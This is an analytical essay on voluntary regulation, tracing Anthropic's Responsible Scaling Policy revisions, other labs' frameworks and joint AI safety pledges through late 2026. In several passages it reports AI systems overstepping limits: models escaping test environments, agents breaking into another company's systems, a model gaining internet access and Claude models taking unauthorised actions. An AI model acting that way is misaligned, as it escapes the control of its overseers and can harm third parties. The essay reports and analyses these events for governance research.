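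Malhotra, in a summary for Stanford GSB (2019), suggests that companies may go beyond what the law requires to signal that they are solving the problem themselves. The experiments show that this strategy could work, but not how often companies use it or whether it has stopped any particular law. They measured what people thought soon after reading about a programme. In real politics, campaigners would be telling the same people that the programme was a sham, and newspapers might later report that it had missed its targets. The experiments also could not detect ways a code might help a law, such as by providing better data or reducing companies' opposition.

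There is little other evidence of this kind. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* notes that scholars had generally not asked whether private rules change what voters want, and describes the work of Malhotra and colleagues as a notable exception.

### How 33/50 depended on enforcement

A voluntary programme can also affect how the government enforces the laws it already has. The EPA's 33/50 programme shows this best, because researchers could match companies' pollution with records of official inspections. By 1995 the EPA had invited 10,167 companies to cut their releases of the 17 chemicals, and 1,294 had accepted. The EPA could not enforce their pledges, so companies were "free to renege", according to Resources' *A Voluntary Approach to Environmental Regulation*. The EPA also said that companies that joined would still face normal enforcement.

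Innes and Sam (2008), in *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law*, doubted this. They followed 319 manufacturers and their 1,257 facilities from 1989 to 1995, and estimated separately what made a company join, how much it then polluted, and how often officials inspected it or took action against it under the Clean Air Act. They also corrected for the possibility that companies that joined would have cut their pollution anyway.

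Companies were more likely to join if they had recently faced a formal enforcement action or had a history of frequent inspections. Roughly half of the companies in the sample joined, and an enforcement action in 1989 or 1990 raised the chance of joining by about 12 percentage points. Regulators then treated members more leniently. By 1995, membership had reduced the number of inspections at a facility by an estimated 37% and the likelihood of an enforcement action by an estimated 44%. These estimates exclude the effect of members' lower pollution, which would have reduced inspections a little further.

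Innes and Sam conclude that officials were quietly rewarding members and that companies joined partly in the hope of being rewarded. There was no written bargain, and regulators may simply have trusted companies that had filed a plan. But if Innes and Sam are right, the programme worked partly because companies wanted to escape inspections under a compulsory law. A government that copied the programme without inspectors would have had less to offer companies for joining.

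Innes and Sam estimate that membership of the programme cut members' emissions by over 45% of their 1990 level. Between 70% and 85% of that cut came in 1992, the programme's first full year, so the stricter 1995 target seems to have added little.

Researchers disagree about whether membership cut pollution at all. Vidovic and Khanna (2011), in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick*, studied 2,034 facilities belonging to 197 companies that had joined, only some of which had made their own facility-level commitments to the EPA. Emissions fell over the years, but the study found no extra reduction from a facility's own commitment. A company that joined might have cleaned up all its plants, including those that had promised nothing, and a comparison within companies would miss that, so this finding doesn't directly contradict Innes and Sam. However, an earlier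 study by Vidovic and Khanna compared companies and found that the apparent benefit vanished after they allowed for changes over time that affected every company. Innes and Sam made a similar allowance and still found a benefit, so the dispute is not settled.

The programme's totals can't settle the question either. Releases of the 17 chemicals fell by over 52% between 1990 and 1996, about twice as fast as releases of other reported chemicals. But companies outside the programme cut theirs by 43%, and an international treaty was already phasing out two of the 17 because they damaged the ozone layer.

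### How long the law would have taken anyway

The carmakers' promise came eleven years before the regulation and seventeen years before it applied in full. The EU's disinformation code came under the Digital Services Act about seven years after it was introduced. That law uses the code's text as a benchmark, whereas the car regulation kept the carmakers' measure and rewrote most of the rest. In both cases the code gave legislators something to build on, which supports the first claim. These intervals don't test the second claim, because nobody knows when either law would have come without the code.

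The historical record would look the same whether ACEA's voluntary code delayed the EU's 2009 car law or hastened it. If the EU would have passed a law in 2003 without the code, the code delayed it by six years. If the EU would otherwise have waited until 2012, perhaps because it lacked data and the industry was united against a law, the code brought the law forward by three years.

Comparing many codes doesn't easily solve the problem. Companies tend to write codes when they fear a law, so laws will often follow codes even if every code causes some delay. Studying only the codes that led to laws also makes the wait look too short. If three codes led to laws after 4, 7 and 11 years, and two more have led to none after 20, the average wait for the first three is about seven years. That average leaves out the two codes that may have prevented a law altogether.

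A code's failure can offset most of the delay the code causes. Suppose a law has a 20% chance of passing each year, for an average wait of five years. A code that halves the chance to 10% doubles the average wait to ten years. But if the code has a clear target and misses it after five years, and the embarrassment raises the chance to 50% a year from then on, the average wait is about 5.3 years, only a few months longer than with no code. Experiments like those of Malhotra and colleagues capture the initial fall in the chance of a law, but not the later rise.

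If this is roughly how politics works, vague codes are the most likely to hold back a law, because their failures are hard to show. Responsible Care's pollution goal, for example, had no number, so nobody could easily announce that the chemical industry had missed it. The carmakers took a much bigger risk by promising a specific figure, 140 g.

Internal records can reduce the uncertainty in a particular case. The best evidence of delay would be a bill that a government had drafted and then shelved because of a code. The evidence for the carmakers is weaker. According to the anonymous Commission official, people inside the Commission already expected, well before the deadline, that the target would be missed, but were reluctant to say so while the agreement was running. The code therefore probably delayed a law by at least a year or two at the end, when the Commission already had the data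 it needed to act. It is much harder to say whether the EU would have been ready to regulate cars in 1998.

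## Frontier AI frameworks that each company can rewrite

The European carmakers made their promise jointly to the Commission, so no single company could change the 140 g target. An AI company writes its own frontier safety framework and can change it alone. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the AI governance research institute GovAI, reports that twelve companies had such a framework by early 2026. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the easiest to test clause by clause because it is the oldest and the company logs its changes.

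### Nine versions of one policy

The table draws on the log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the current version as of November 2026, and on Williams and Freund's comparison of the texts. It leaves out many smaller changes. Anthropic doesn't use the labels in the last column.

| Version | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | First version | – |
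| 2.0, October 2024 | Doubles the longest interval between full evaluations, from three months to six | Loosening |
| 2.0 | Makes early signs that a model can copy itself a reason for more testing, not for ASL-3 safeguards | Loosening |
| 2.0 | Lets Anthropic weaken its safeguards if a rival is about to cross a threshold without equivalent ones | Loosening |
| 2.0 | Adds a threshold for models that can significantly advance AI research | Tightening |
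| 2.0 | Requires reports on capabilities and safeguards, with input from outside experts | Tightening |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Adds a threshold for models that could help states develop weapons | Tightening |
| 2.1 | Drops the promise to write tests for the next safety level in advance | Loosening |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Excludes more kinds of insider from the thieves that ASL-3 security must stop | Loosening |
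| 3.0, February 2026 | Drops the implied promise to pause | Loosening |
| 3.0 | Turns protection against theft by states into a recommendation for the industry | Loosening |
| 3.0 | Requires a public Risk Report every three to six months, and outside review in some cases | Tightening |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Defines the AI research threshold more precisely and confirms that Anthropic may pause whenever it likes | Clarification |
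| 3.2, April 2026 | Lets Anthropic's trust demand an outside review, and requires its approval of the reviewers | Tightening |
| 3.3, May 2026 | Redraws the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons | Clarification, by Anthropic's account |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Narrows the AI research threshold | Loosening |
| 3.4 | Guarantees the full Risk Report to at least 200 employees instead of all regular staff | Loosening |
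| 3.4 | Requires Anthropic to disclose that it has made each redaction | Tightening |

Anthropic mostly tightened its rules on what it must publish and who may check it, and mostly loosened its rules on what it must do when a model becomes dangerous. Version 2.0 of SBTi's net-zero standard similarly added audits but made the net-zero target optional. Both codes dropped requirements as they were revised, so neither only tightened over time.

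Some changes are hard to classify as tightening or loosening. In October 2024 Anthropic stopped having its board approve fixed tests in advance and began requiring staff to make a case that each model was well short of every threshold. This rightly puts the burden of proof on the company, but outsiders can no longer tell beforehand what result would count as a failure.

### The revisions of 2024 and 2025

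When Anthropic published version 2.0 of its policy, it admitted that it had fallen short of the letter of the first version in four ways. It had finished its latest evaluations three days late. Some tests left out basic ways of drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step. The company had replaced a set of trial tasks without updating the policy. In one subject, its tests weren't designed to establish the promised safety margin, a sixfold buffer in computing power before a model became dangerous.

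Members of Responsible Care kept such lapses to themselves, so Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing its own. But it then relaxed two of the rules it had not met. It doubled the interval between tests from three months to six and replaced the buffer with informal estimates. It said that the three-month cycle made teams test often instead of well, and that nobody knew how to measure the buffer. Both reasons are plausible, but Anthropic missed the deadline by three days and then gave itself three more months, so this episode does not show that the deadline constrained it.

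A critic's comparison from the same year, *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, also points out that the first policy covered "containment", which included stopping a model from escaping on its own, whereas version 2.0 covered only security against theft. The critic conceded that the first policy had hardly addressed escape at ASL-3 either. In the summer of 2026, models from several companies escaped their test environments.

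In March 2025, Anthropic removed the part of its policy that was meant to make it stricter over time, a commitment to write the tests for each level by the time the company developed models at the level below. Its reason was that dangerous capabilities don't arrive in neat levels. The log at the back of the policy records this decision, but the company's web page described the revision as "minor updates" and mentioned only the replacement, a promise to reconsider the thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. Within two months, Anthropic applied ASL-3 safeguards for the first time.

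Anthropic also narrowed its ASL-3 security standard just before it had to meet it. The standard had always excluded "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees working for a foreign government. In May 2025 Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude all state-compromised insiders, along with sophisticated insiders acting for themselves. It argued that the biological danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to result from a jailbreak (a trick that gets a model to ignore its restrictions) than from theft by one of a few capable employees. This may be right, but an outsider cannot tell whether the company changed the standard because the danger was small or because the standard was hard to meet.

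### The rewrite of February 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opened by calling the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 omits this sentence. It divides safeguards into those Anthropic plans to adopt regardless of what its rivals do and those it recommends for the whole industry but "cannot commit to following" alone.

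The first list includes keeping safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3. The second includes security at about level 4 on a five-level scale from RAND, an American research organisation. Level 4 is meant to stop hackers working for governments from stealing a model's weights. At the most demanding thresholds, the company would also need a strong argument that its models will not cause a catastrophe.

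Anthropic's reason is that the danger depends on the whole industry. If a careful company stops and the others don't, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen. It also argued that the old policy gave it a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since that could trigger a very expensive upgrade or a pause.

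Anthropic removed one threshold when its models were close to it. On 10 February 2026, the company said it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had reached "AI R&D-4", the ability to do the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Crossing that threshold would have required Anthropic to explain in detail how it had addressed the risk of a model pursuing its own goals. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its framework removed the threshold and kept only a higher one. Anthropic had already begun publishing similar analyses for its strongest models and continued to do them, but they were no longer required.

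In place of the old promises, the company must now maintain a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that it describes as ambitious but not binding. It promises to "strive to avoid" lowering a goal just because it cannot reach it. The early record is good. By April it had launched the unconventional security research projects it had planned. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that in October, almost three months early, the company finished an automated system for finding jailbreaks in its defences against biological weapons. The system was meant to match or beat all the outsiders who take part in the company's bug bounty, which pays people for finding such flaws, but Anthropic both set that goal and judged whether it had been met.

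### Anthropic's verdict and GovAI's

When Anthropic released version 3.0 of its policy, it assessed whether its original hopes had been met. It found that the policy had pushed the company to build stronger safeguards, especially classifiers, which are separate AI systems that screen questions and answers for dangerous content. It also found that ASL-3 was feasible at a reasonable cost. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and legislators in California, New York and the EU drew on the idea when they required companies to publish frameworks.

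But the thresholds did not prompt anyone to act, because it was rarely clear whether a model had crossed one. Anthropic's models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer show that the risk is low, but passing those tests does not prove that the risk is high. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available before such studies end. Governments also moved more slowly than the company had hoped. The strongest protection Anthropic had in mind may be beyond any company, since RAND judged its level 5 "currently not possible".

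This candid assessment counts against two steps of the incremental argument. Anthropic's tests became less conclusive as its models came closer to being dangerous, and the government help it was counting on for the most expensive safeguards has not come. However, Anthropic was explaining why it had relaxed its own policy, so it had an incentive to conclude that the obstacles were external.

Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first but came to view it more favourably. They point out that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place, and that no other company explained its decisions to go ahead with risky models in such a structured way. They think that if Anthropic was never going to pause, it was better to admit it. They worry most that the company is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that others will copy the weaker commitments without the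 new reporting. They also argue that if only collective action can solve the problem, Anthropic should be campaigning harder for regulation. They suggest promises it could have kept regardless of what its rivals did, such as a minimum number of staff for the Roadmap's goals.

### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Critics complained that Anthropic had let people believe its promise to pause was binding. Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, answered them in a post. According to Williams and Freund, he accepts that moving away from "implied unilateral commitments" to pause is the biggest change in the new policy. He defends the change by arguing that even the ASL-3 safeguards took enormous effort, that the highest level of security is out of reach for now, and that sufficient regulation does not look likely.

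The dispute is partly about the word "implied". Under a footnote in version 2.0, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards if another developer had crossed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then argue to the American government for regulation. Anyone who read the footnote knew that the promise to pause depended on what rivals did.

That clause had itself loosened the policy, however. The 2023 version allowed weaker safeguards only in an extreme emergency. Anthropic added the broader clause in October 2024 but did not list it among that revision's "most notable changes" in the policy's log. It wrote there instead that it was maintaining its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

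Karnofsky is right that the promise was conditional by the time Anthropic dropped it. But as the critics point out, it was firmer at first, and Anthropic did little to tell people when it changed. Williams and Freund also fault the company for not correcting the impression that the promise was binding.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, covered four risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and models acting on their own. In April 2025, OpenAI loosened the framework by no longer tracking persuasion and tightened it by requiring written reports on safeguards. It also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable protection. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it would not meaningfully add to the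 overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival. These conditions are stricter than those in Anthropic's footnote, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

OpenAI began a larger rewrite of its framework in August 2026, after its agents had broken into another company's systems during a test. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, it had introduced safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a model is safe enough. A model now needs a review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. These changes tighten the framework and apply earlier in a model's life than the original rule about what OpenAI could release.

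The first version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, in May 2024, postponed matching safeguards to capabilities. The second, in February 2025, recommended a security level for each dangerous capability. But DeepMind addressed these recommendations to the whole industry and warned that its own adoption might depend on whether other companies did the same. Anthropic's division of February 2026 is close to this position. In September 2025, five months after OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation. It also extended its safety reviews to some models used only inside the company.

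The companies copied the general design of one another's frameworks, but by April 2025 all three had also reserved some freedom to adjust to less careful rivals. In a race to the top, they would be expected to copy one another's strictest clauses. The conditional pledges modelled by Han and colleagues suggest that such freedom can be sensible. But in that model the rival or an outside institution penalised anyone who broke a pledge, whereas under these frameworks the company that wants to relax its rules also decides whether its rivals have given it a reason.

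### Crossing a threshold in November 2026

Version 3 soon faced a test when Anthropic told investors on 10 November 2026 that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found the statement in an amended prospectus but no separate announcement on the company's website.

A company meets this threshold if its models can replace all of its researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the rate of progress doubles for reasons that plausibly include AI doing the research. In the policy's example, computing power and efficiency each normally triple in a year, so models improve ninefold. Doubling the rate of progress would mean two years' improvement in one, or 81-fold (9 × 9).

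Anthropic based its finding on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. This is reasonable for a warning system, because by the time benchmarks show that research has sped up, the research is already done. A week earlier, the company had admitted to investors that it had in the past noticed such an acceleration only afterwards.

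METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined the private version of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, METR calculated that the private figures implied an acceleration of 1.97 times, against a threshold of 2. In the policy's illustration, that means 76-fold progress in a year instead of 81-fold. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold. In early November, Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's published findings that they had.

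Anthropic had revised this threshold on 8 July, a week before the date the Risk Report covers. Under the revision, the threshold is not met if AI tools make progress twice as fast as it would have been without them but only offset a slowdown from other causes, leaving the overall pace unchanged. This is reasonable, since the threshold is meant to catch a runaway process in which AI improves AI ever faster. There is no sign that the revision changed the result in July. But when a measurement is as close to the threshold as 1.97, a small change to the definition can decide whether a duty applies, and the company that would bear the duty writes the definition.

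Crossing the threshold has modest consequences compared with those in the old policy. Under version 2.2, a similar finding would have called for security against theft by states, and for a pause until that security was ready, unless Anthropic used its escape clause. Under version 3.4, the company must pursue its Roadmap goals and report on its progress. These goals include keeping records of all critical AI development and using AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by staff or models.

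An appendix does require delays in two situations. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no rival will soon have such a capable model, it must delay until it has a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every rival with such a model is handling the risk well, it must do at least as well before proceeding. Neither duty applies in a close race against a careless competitor, which is the situation Anthropic gave as its reason for rewriting the policy.

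### What the Risk Reports have added

The Risk Reports are the strongest part of version 3. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) sets out eight claims about why its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' wishes, and discusses how those claims could be wrong, for instance if the models have greater hidden abilities than the company believes. Readers can dispute an argument like this much more easily than a bare statement that a model is safe.

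But they often cannot check the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. This is a real dilemma, because publishing ways to speed up AI research could increase the risk from it. METR was at least free to state its main conclusions and disclose the redactions.

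The terms of an earlier review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), let Anthropic veto publication, though the company neither did so nor redacted anything. Reviewers have more protection in a formal review under version 3.4, where Anthropic can stop them from revealing confidential information but not from criticising the company. Such a review is required only when a report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out important information.

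The November finding makes it unclear whether this duty now applies. A model counts as highly capable if it crosses the AI research threshold, but Anthropic found that the company's overall progress had crossed that threshold. The day before the filing, Anthropic wrote that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold. Under version 3.2, the trust could settle the matter by requesting a review.

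### Pauses that no clause required

While the written duties weakened, companies began to slow down in practice. In August 2026 OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. From 20 September to 1 October it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models altogether, because a research model had gained limited internet access.

Anthropic had paused some of its training by the start of September, after Claude models took unauthorised actions during tests deliberately run without the models' normal cyber safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and stopped developing new product features. Each reassigned team had to meet set security criteria before it could return to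 its previous work.

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive announced a further delay. The company would start pretraining, the longest and most expensive stage of training, for its next model in January instead of November. Separately, Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its classifiers against misuse improved, though CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) describes the pretraining delay as a delayed release. Anthropic had also limited its own staff's use of one model. As an experiment, it promised not to use any new frontier model for research into better AI for the first 14 days after training it.

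Williams and Freund had thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause under its old promise. Within nine months of dropping that promise, the company had paused some training and delayed a model. The written commitment was therefore not necessary for a short pause, but nobody knows whether the company would have paused for longer if the promise had still applied.

The delay probably has little effect. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used a forecasting model from his group, the AI Futures Project, to estimate that six weeks without pretraining would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. He thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Research continues during those weeks, so the company still makes most of the progress it would have made otherwise.

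The 14-day wait could matter more. If Anthropic kept it throughout the period when AI is taking over AI research, Lifland estimates that it would delay an AI as good as the best human AI researchers by about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) puts the delay to superintelligence at 37 days, but it uses the same forecasting model, so the two results don't confirm each other. In both cases the effect is limited because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

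Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares Anthropic to a driver near a cliff in thick fog who slows from 90 km/h to 85 when he should stop. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, considers a full stop neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and the technology promises great benefits. He wants a law requiring every company to wait 60 to 90 days. If the danger is as close as both men believe, the forecasts give little reason to think that one company's brief delay would directly make anyone much safer. Its value would have to come from better safeguards built in the meantime, or from rivals who also delay.

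### How long practice can run ahead of the rules

Amodei expects rivals to follow. He writes that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This could help spread practices that attract talented people, but it is less clear that it would sustain a long delay, since a company that falls behind may also become less attractive to recruits.

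The earlier example of sunk costs suggests that companies are more likely to keep using classifiers and automated systems for finding jailbreaks than to keep pausing. These tools are expensive to develop, but once a company has them, it saves less by giving them up. Each extra week of a pause adds a new cost, which the earlier weeks do nothing to reduce. The pauses of August and September also followed embarrassing incidents. If the theory about threats of law is right, companies will be less willing to pause once public attention fades, unless a law is in place by then.

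Investors did not punish the November delay. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the news. One morning of trading is weak evidence, and investors may also have thought the delay would cost the company almost nothing.

The company's prospectus gives more reason for doubt. In October, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read it as tying the business to AI that improves AI and warning that the company would otherwise lose to its rivals. He also concluded that Anthropic would not slow down on its own, which proved too pessimistic when it did so briefly a month later. His view that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust matters more for later revisions. If he is right, the trust's new power over outside reviews depends on their willingness to respect it.

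Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a non-profit on AI standards, told Fortune (2026) in September that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions to slow down. The November delay does not meet that standard. Amodei said he might extend it if he was "not satisfied" with progress on safety by January, which leaves the decision to the company's judgement.

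He also hopes to formalise the company's voluntary steps over time. The current policy already requires Anthropic to report noteworthy departures from any safeguard that a Risk Report describes. If the next report describes the 14-day wait, quietly abandoning it would breach the policy, but the company could still drop it openly as long as it explained why.

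## Joint AI pledges, outside audits and statutes

AI companies also made three main joint safety pledges to governments between July 2023 and September 2026. A joint pledge should be harder to weaken than a company's own framework, because no signatory can rewrite the text alone. Meanwhile, California, New York and the European Union passed laws on the same subject. These laws differ most in how much they specify about a framework's contents.

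### The pledges of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight commitments with the White House. Eight more companies, including IBM and Nvidia, joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised to have insiders and outsiders attack their models to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), to share information about risks, to guard the weights of unreleased models, and to reward people who report flaws. The other four commitments covered labels for AI-made content, public reports on what models can do, research on harms to society, and the use of AI on problems such as climate change.

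The first seven companies made these promises only for models more powerful than any already on the market, so a company that stayed slightly behind the leader would not have been bound by them. The September text covered such companies too, because it applied to any model more powerful than the signatory's own best one. The commitments were meant to last until regulation on the same issues came into force. They had no deadlines, and the White House set up no way of checking whether companies kept them.

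In May 2024 sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, and four more joined later. The signatories included Chinese and Emirati companies as well as American ones. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to set thresholds in it beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. Each also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. This extended the if-then commitment from a few companies' policies to much of the industry.

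The Seoul pledge concentrated on severe risks, though it also repeated some earlier promises, such as helping users recognise AI-made content. On severe risks it was clearly stricter than the 2023 commitments, because it set a deadline, required a document that anyone could check had been published, and included a promise not to develop or deploy a model if companies could not keep its risks below set thresholds.

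Many signatories missed the deadline. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published a framework by December 2025, ten months after the deadline. Ten of them were among the original sixteen signatories. IBM, Mistral and Samsung had signed in Seoul but were not on the list, and the pledge set no penalty for missing the deadline. The promise to stop was also weaker than it sounded, because each company set its own thresholds and could change them later, as Anthropic did.

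### How well companies kept the 2023 pledge

The best evidence on compliance concerns the first pledge. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 signatories. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. The commitment on model weights, for example, became three indicators: cybersecurity practices, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff can access the weights. A company earned a point if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it met the indicator. The researchers ignored leaks and press reports.

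The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 points, and Apple came last with 13%, or four points. Apple had signed less than six months before the cut-off, which partly explains its low score. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's joint safety body, took the top six places with at least 60% each.

Companies did worst on guarding model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven of the sixteen scored zero. The other five, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, earned about eight of a possible 15 points between them. This is a poor result for a safeguard that matters a great deal if a model is dangerous. But the scores probably understate what companies were doing, because a company has good reason not to disclose how it protects its weights from theft. Some signatories also had few weights of their own to protect, because they mostly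 built products on other companies' models.

The study measured disclosure. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, so a company could have kept its word on the other seven and still scored badly. A company could also have earned points for work it would have done without any pledge. Wang and colleagues suggest that, six months after signing, companies should report what they did for each commitment and whether they changed anything because of it. They also want more precise wording, which is a fair request because promises such as "empower" safety teams are vague.

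The Seoul pledge partly addressed this criticism, since it is easy to check whether a framework exists. But while this study scored the earlier promises, nobody has similarly scored all the Seoul signatories on whether they follow their frameworks.

### The accord of September 2026

The third pledge followed a summer in which AI agents broke out of test environments and attacked real systems. The government first responded on 4 August 2026, when the leading companies met officials at the White House and agreed to a voluntary arrangement for government reviews of frontier models. The arrangement was hard to judge from outside because the administration kept the rules private, which also annoyed smaller developers, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*.

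President Donald Trump publicly released the accord of 29 September as "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence", also called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI, signed it. Amazon and Microsoft, which had signed both earlier pledges, did not.

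It fits on one page and makes four commitments:

- The company adopts internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended.
- It gives an internal team enough authority to stop models from hacking into systems.
- It brings in independent outside auditors.
- An independent committee of its board reviews reports on how well the controls are working.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) notes that it states no consequences for a company that ignores it. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta presented it as industries usually present a first code, telling reporters that "this is a start", according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

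On 3 December the White House then published dates that the six companies had agreed with its AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that by 31 December 2026 each company must form its safety team, hire an outside auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each must have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee.

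If the companies keep to these dates, they will have hired outside auditors about three and a half years after their first joint pledge, much sooner than under Responsible Care or the EU's disinformation code. But Responsible Care required chemical companies to obtain a certificate by a fixed date, while the AI agreement sets no deadline for finishing an audit, so one could run into 2028 without anyone breaking the agreement. The companies must also hire auditors a month before they need to have standards to be audited against, and each company writes its own standards. An auditor could therefore confirm that a company follows its own rules without assessing whether those rules are adequate. Responsible Care audits had much the same limit.

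Reactions to the accord depended partly on people's views of self-regulation. Londoño (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls it "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, but warns that it leaves other questions about frontier AI unanswered. Wheeler (2026), a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, is more critical, objecting in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* that companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The December dates do not answer that objection, because they set when a company must have standards but not what the standards must require. They do lend some support to Londoño's more hopeful view, since outsiders can at least check in January whether each company has named an auditor and published a roadmap.

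Companies that break the accord may face one indirect penalty. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers, and it has long used this power against companies that break their own published privacy policies. A company that announced an audit and never held one might face a similar case. However, when Trump listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, he named the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA but, as Duball noted, not the FTC. Deception would also be hard to prove if the promise is as vague as "robust internal controls".

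### Whether each pledge was stricter than the last

| | White House, July 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 | White House, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 7, later 16 | 16, later 20 | 6 |
| Main content | Eight commitments on testing, security, labelling, reporting and research | A published framework with risk thresholds and safeguards | Internal controls, a safety team, outside auditors and a board committee |
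| Promise to withhold a dangerous model | No | Yes, if safeguards cannot keep risks below the company's thresholds | No |
| Dates | None | Framework due by February 2025 | None at first; December 2026 and January 2027 added later |
| Outside checks | Outside red-teaming of models | Companies explain what part outsiders play, if any | An outside auditor, with no date for finishing |
| Penalties | None | None | None |

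The second pledge tightened the first on severe risks, but it is less clear whether the third tightened the second. The third has the strongest check, because an auditor examines the company as well as its models. Yet it drops the Seoul text's most demanding promise, to withhold a model, and its dates apply to far fewer companies. The Seoul pledge still formally stands, and Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI signed all three, so arguably their promises add up. But no sponsor has kept a running list of each company's commitments. All six companies that signed in 2026 had already published frameworks, so the new accord put no pressure on the Seoul signatories that had not.

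When governments and companies write a new pledge for each occasion, an old promise can lapse without anyone deleting it, which differs from both steady tightening and a lack of progress. The corporate climate targets that disappeared before 2020 lapsed in the same way. A trade association that revises its code, by contrast, has to decide what to do with each old clause, and anyone can compare the two versions.

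Penalties never changed, which is a bad sign if the free-riding argument is right. The audits will, in principle, make cheating easier to detect, but a company that an auditor catches faces only bad publicity. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, says outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". Bogen's list includes standards of measurement, a way to tell outsiders when a model fails a check, and an obligation to fix the problem, none of which the accord has so far.

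### California and New York

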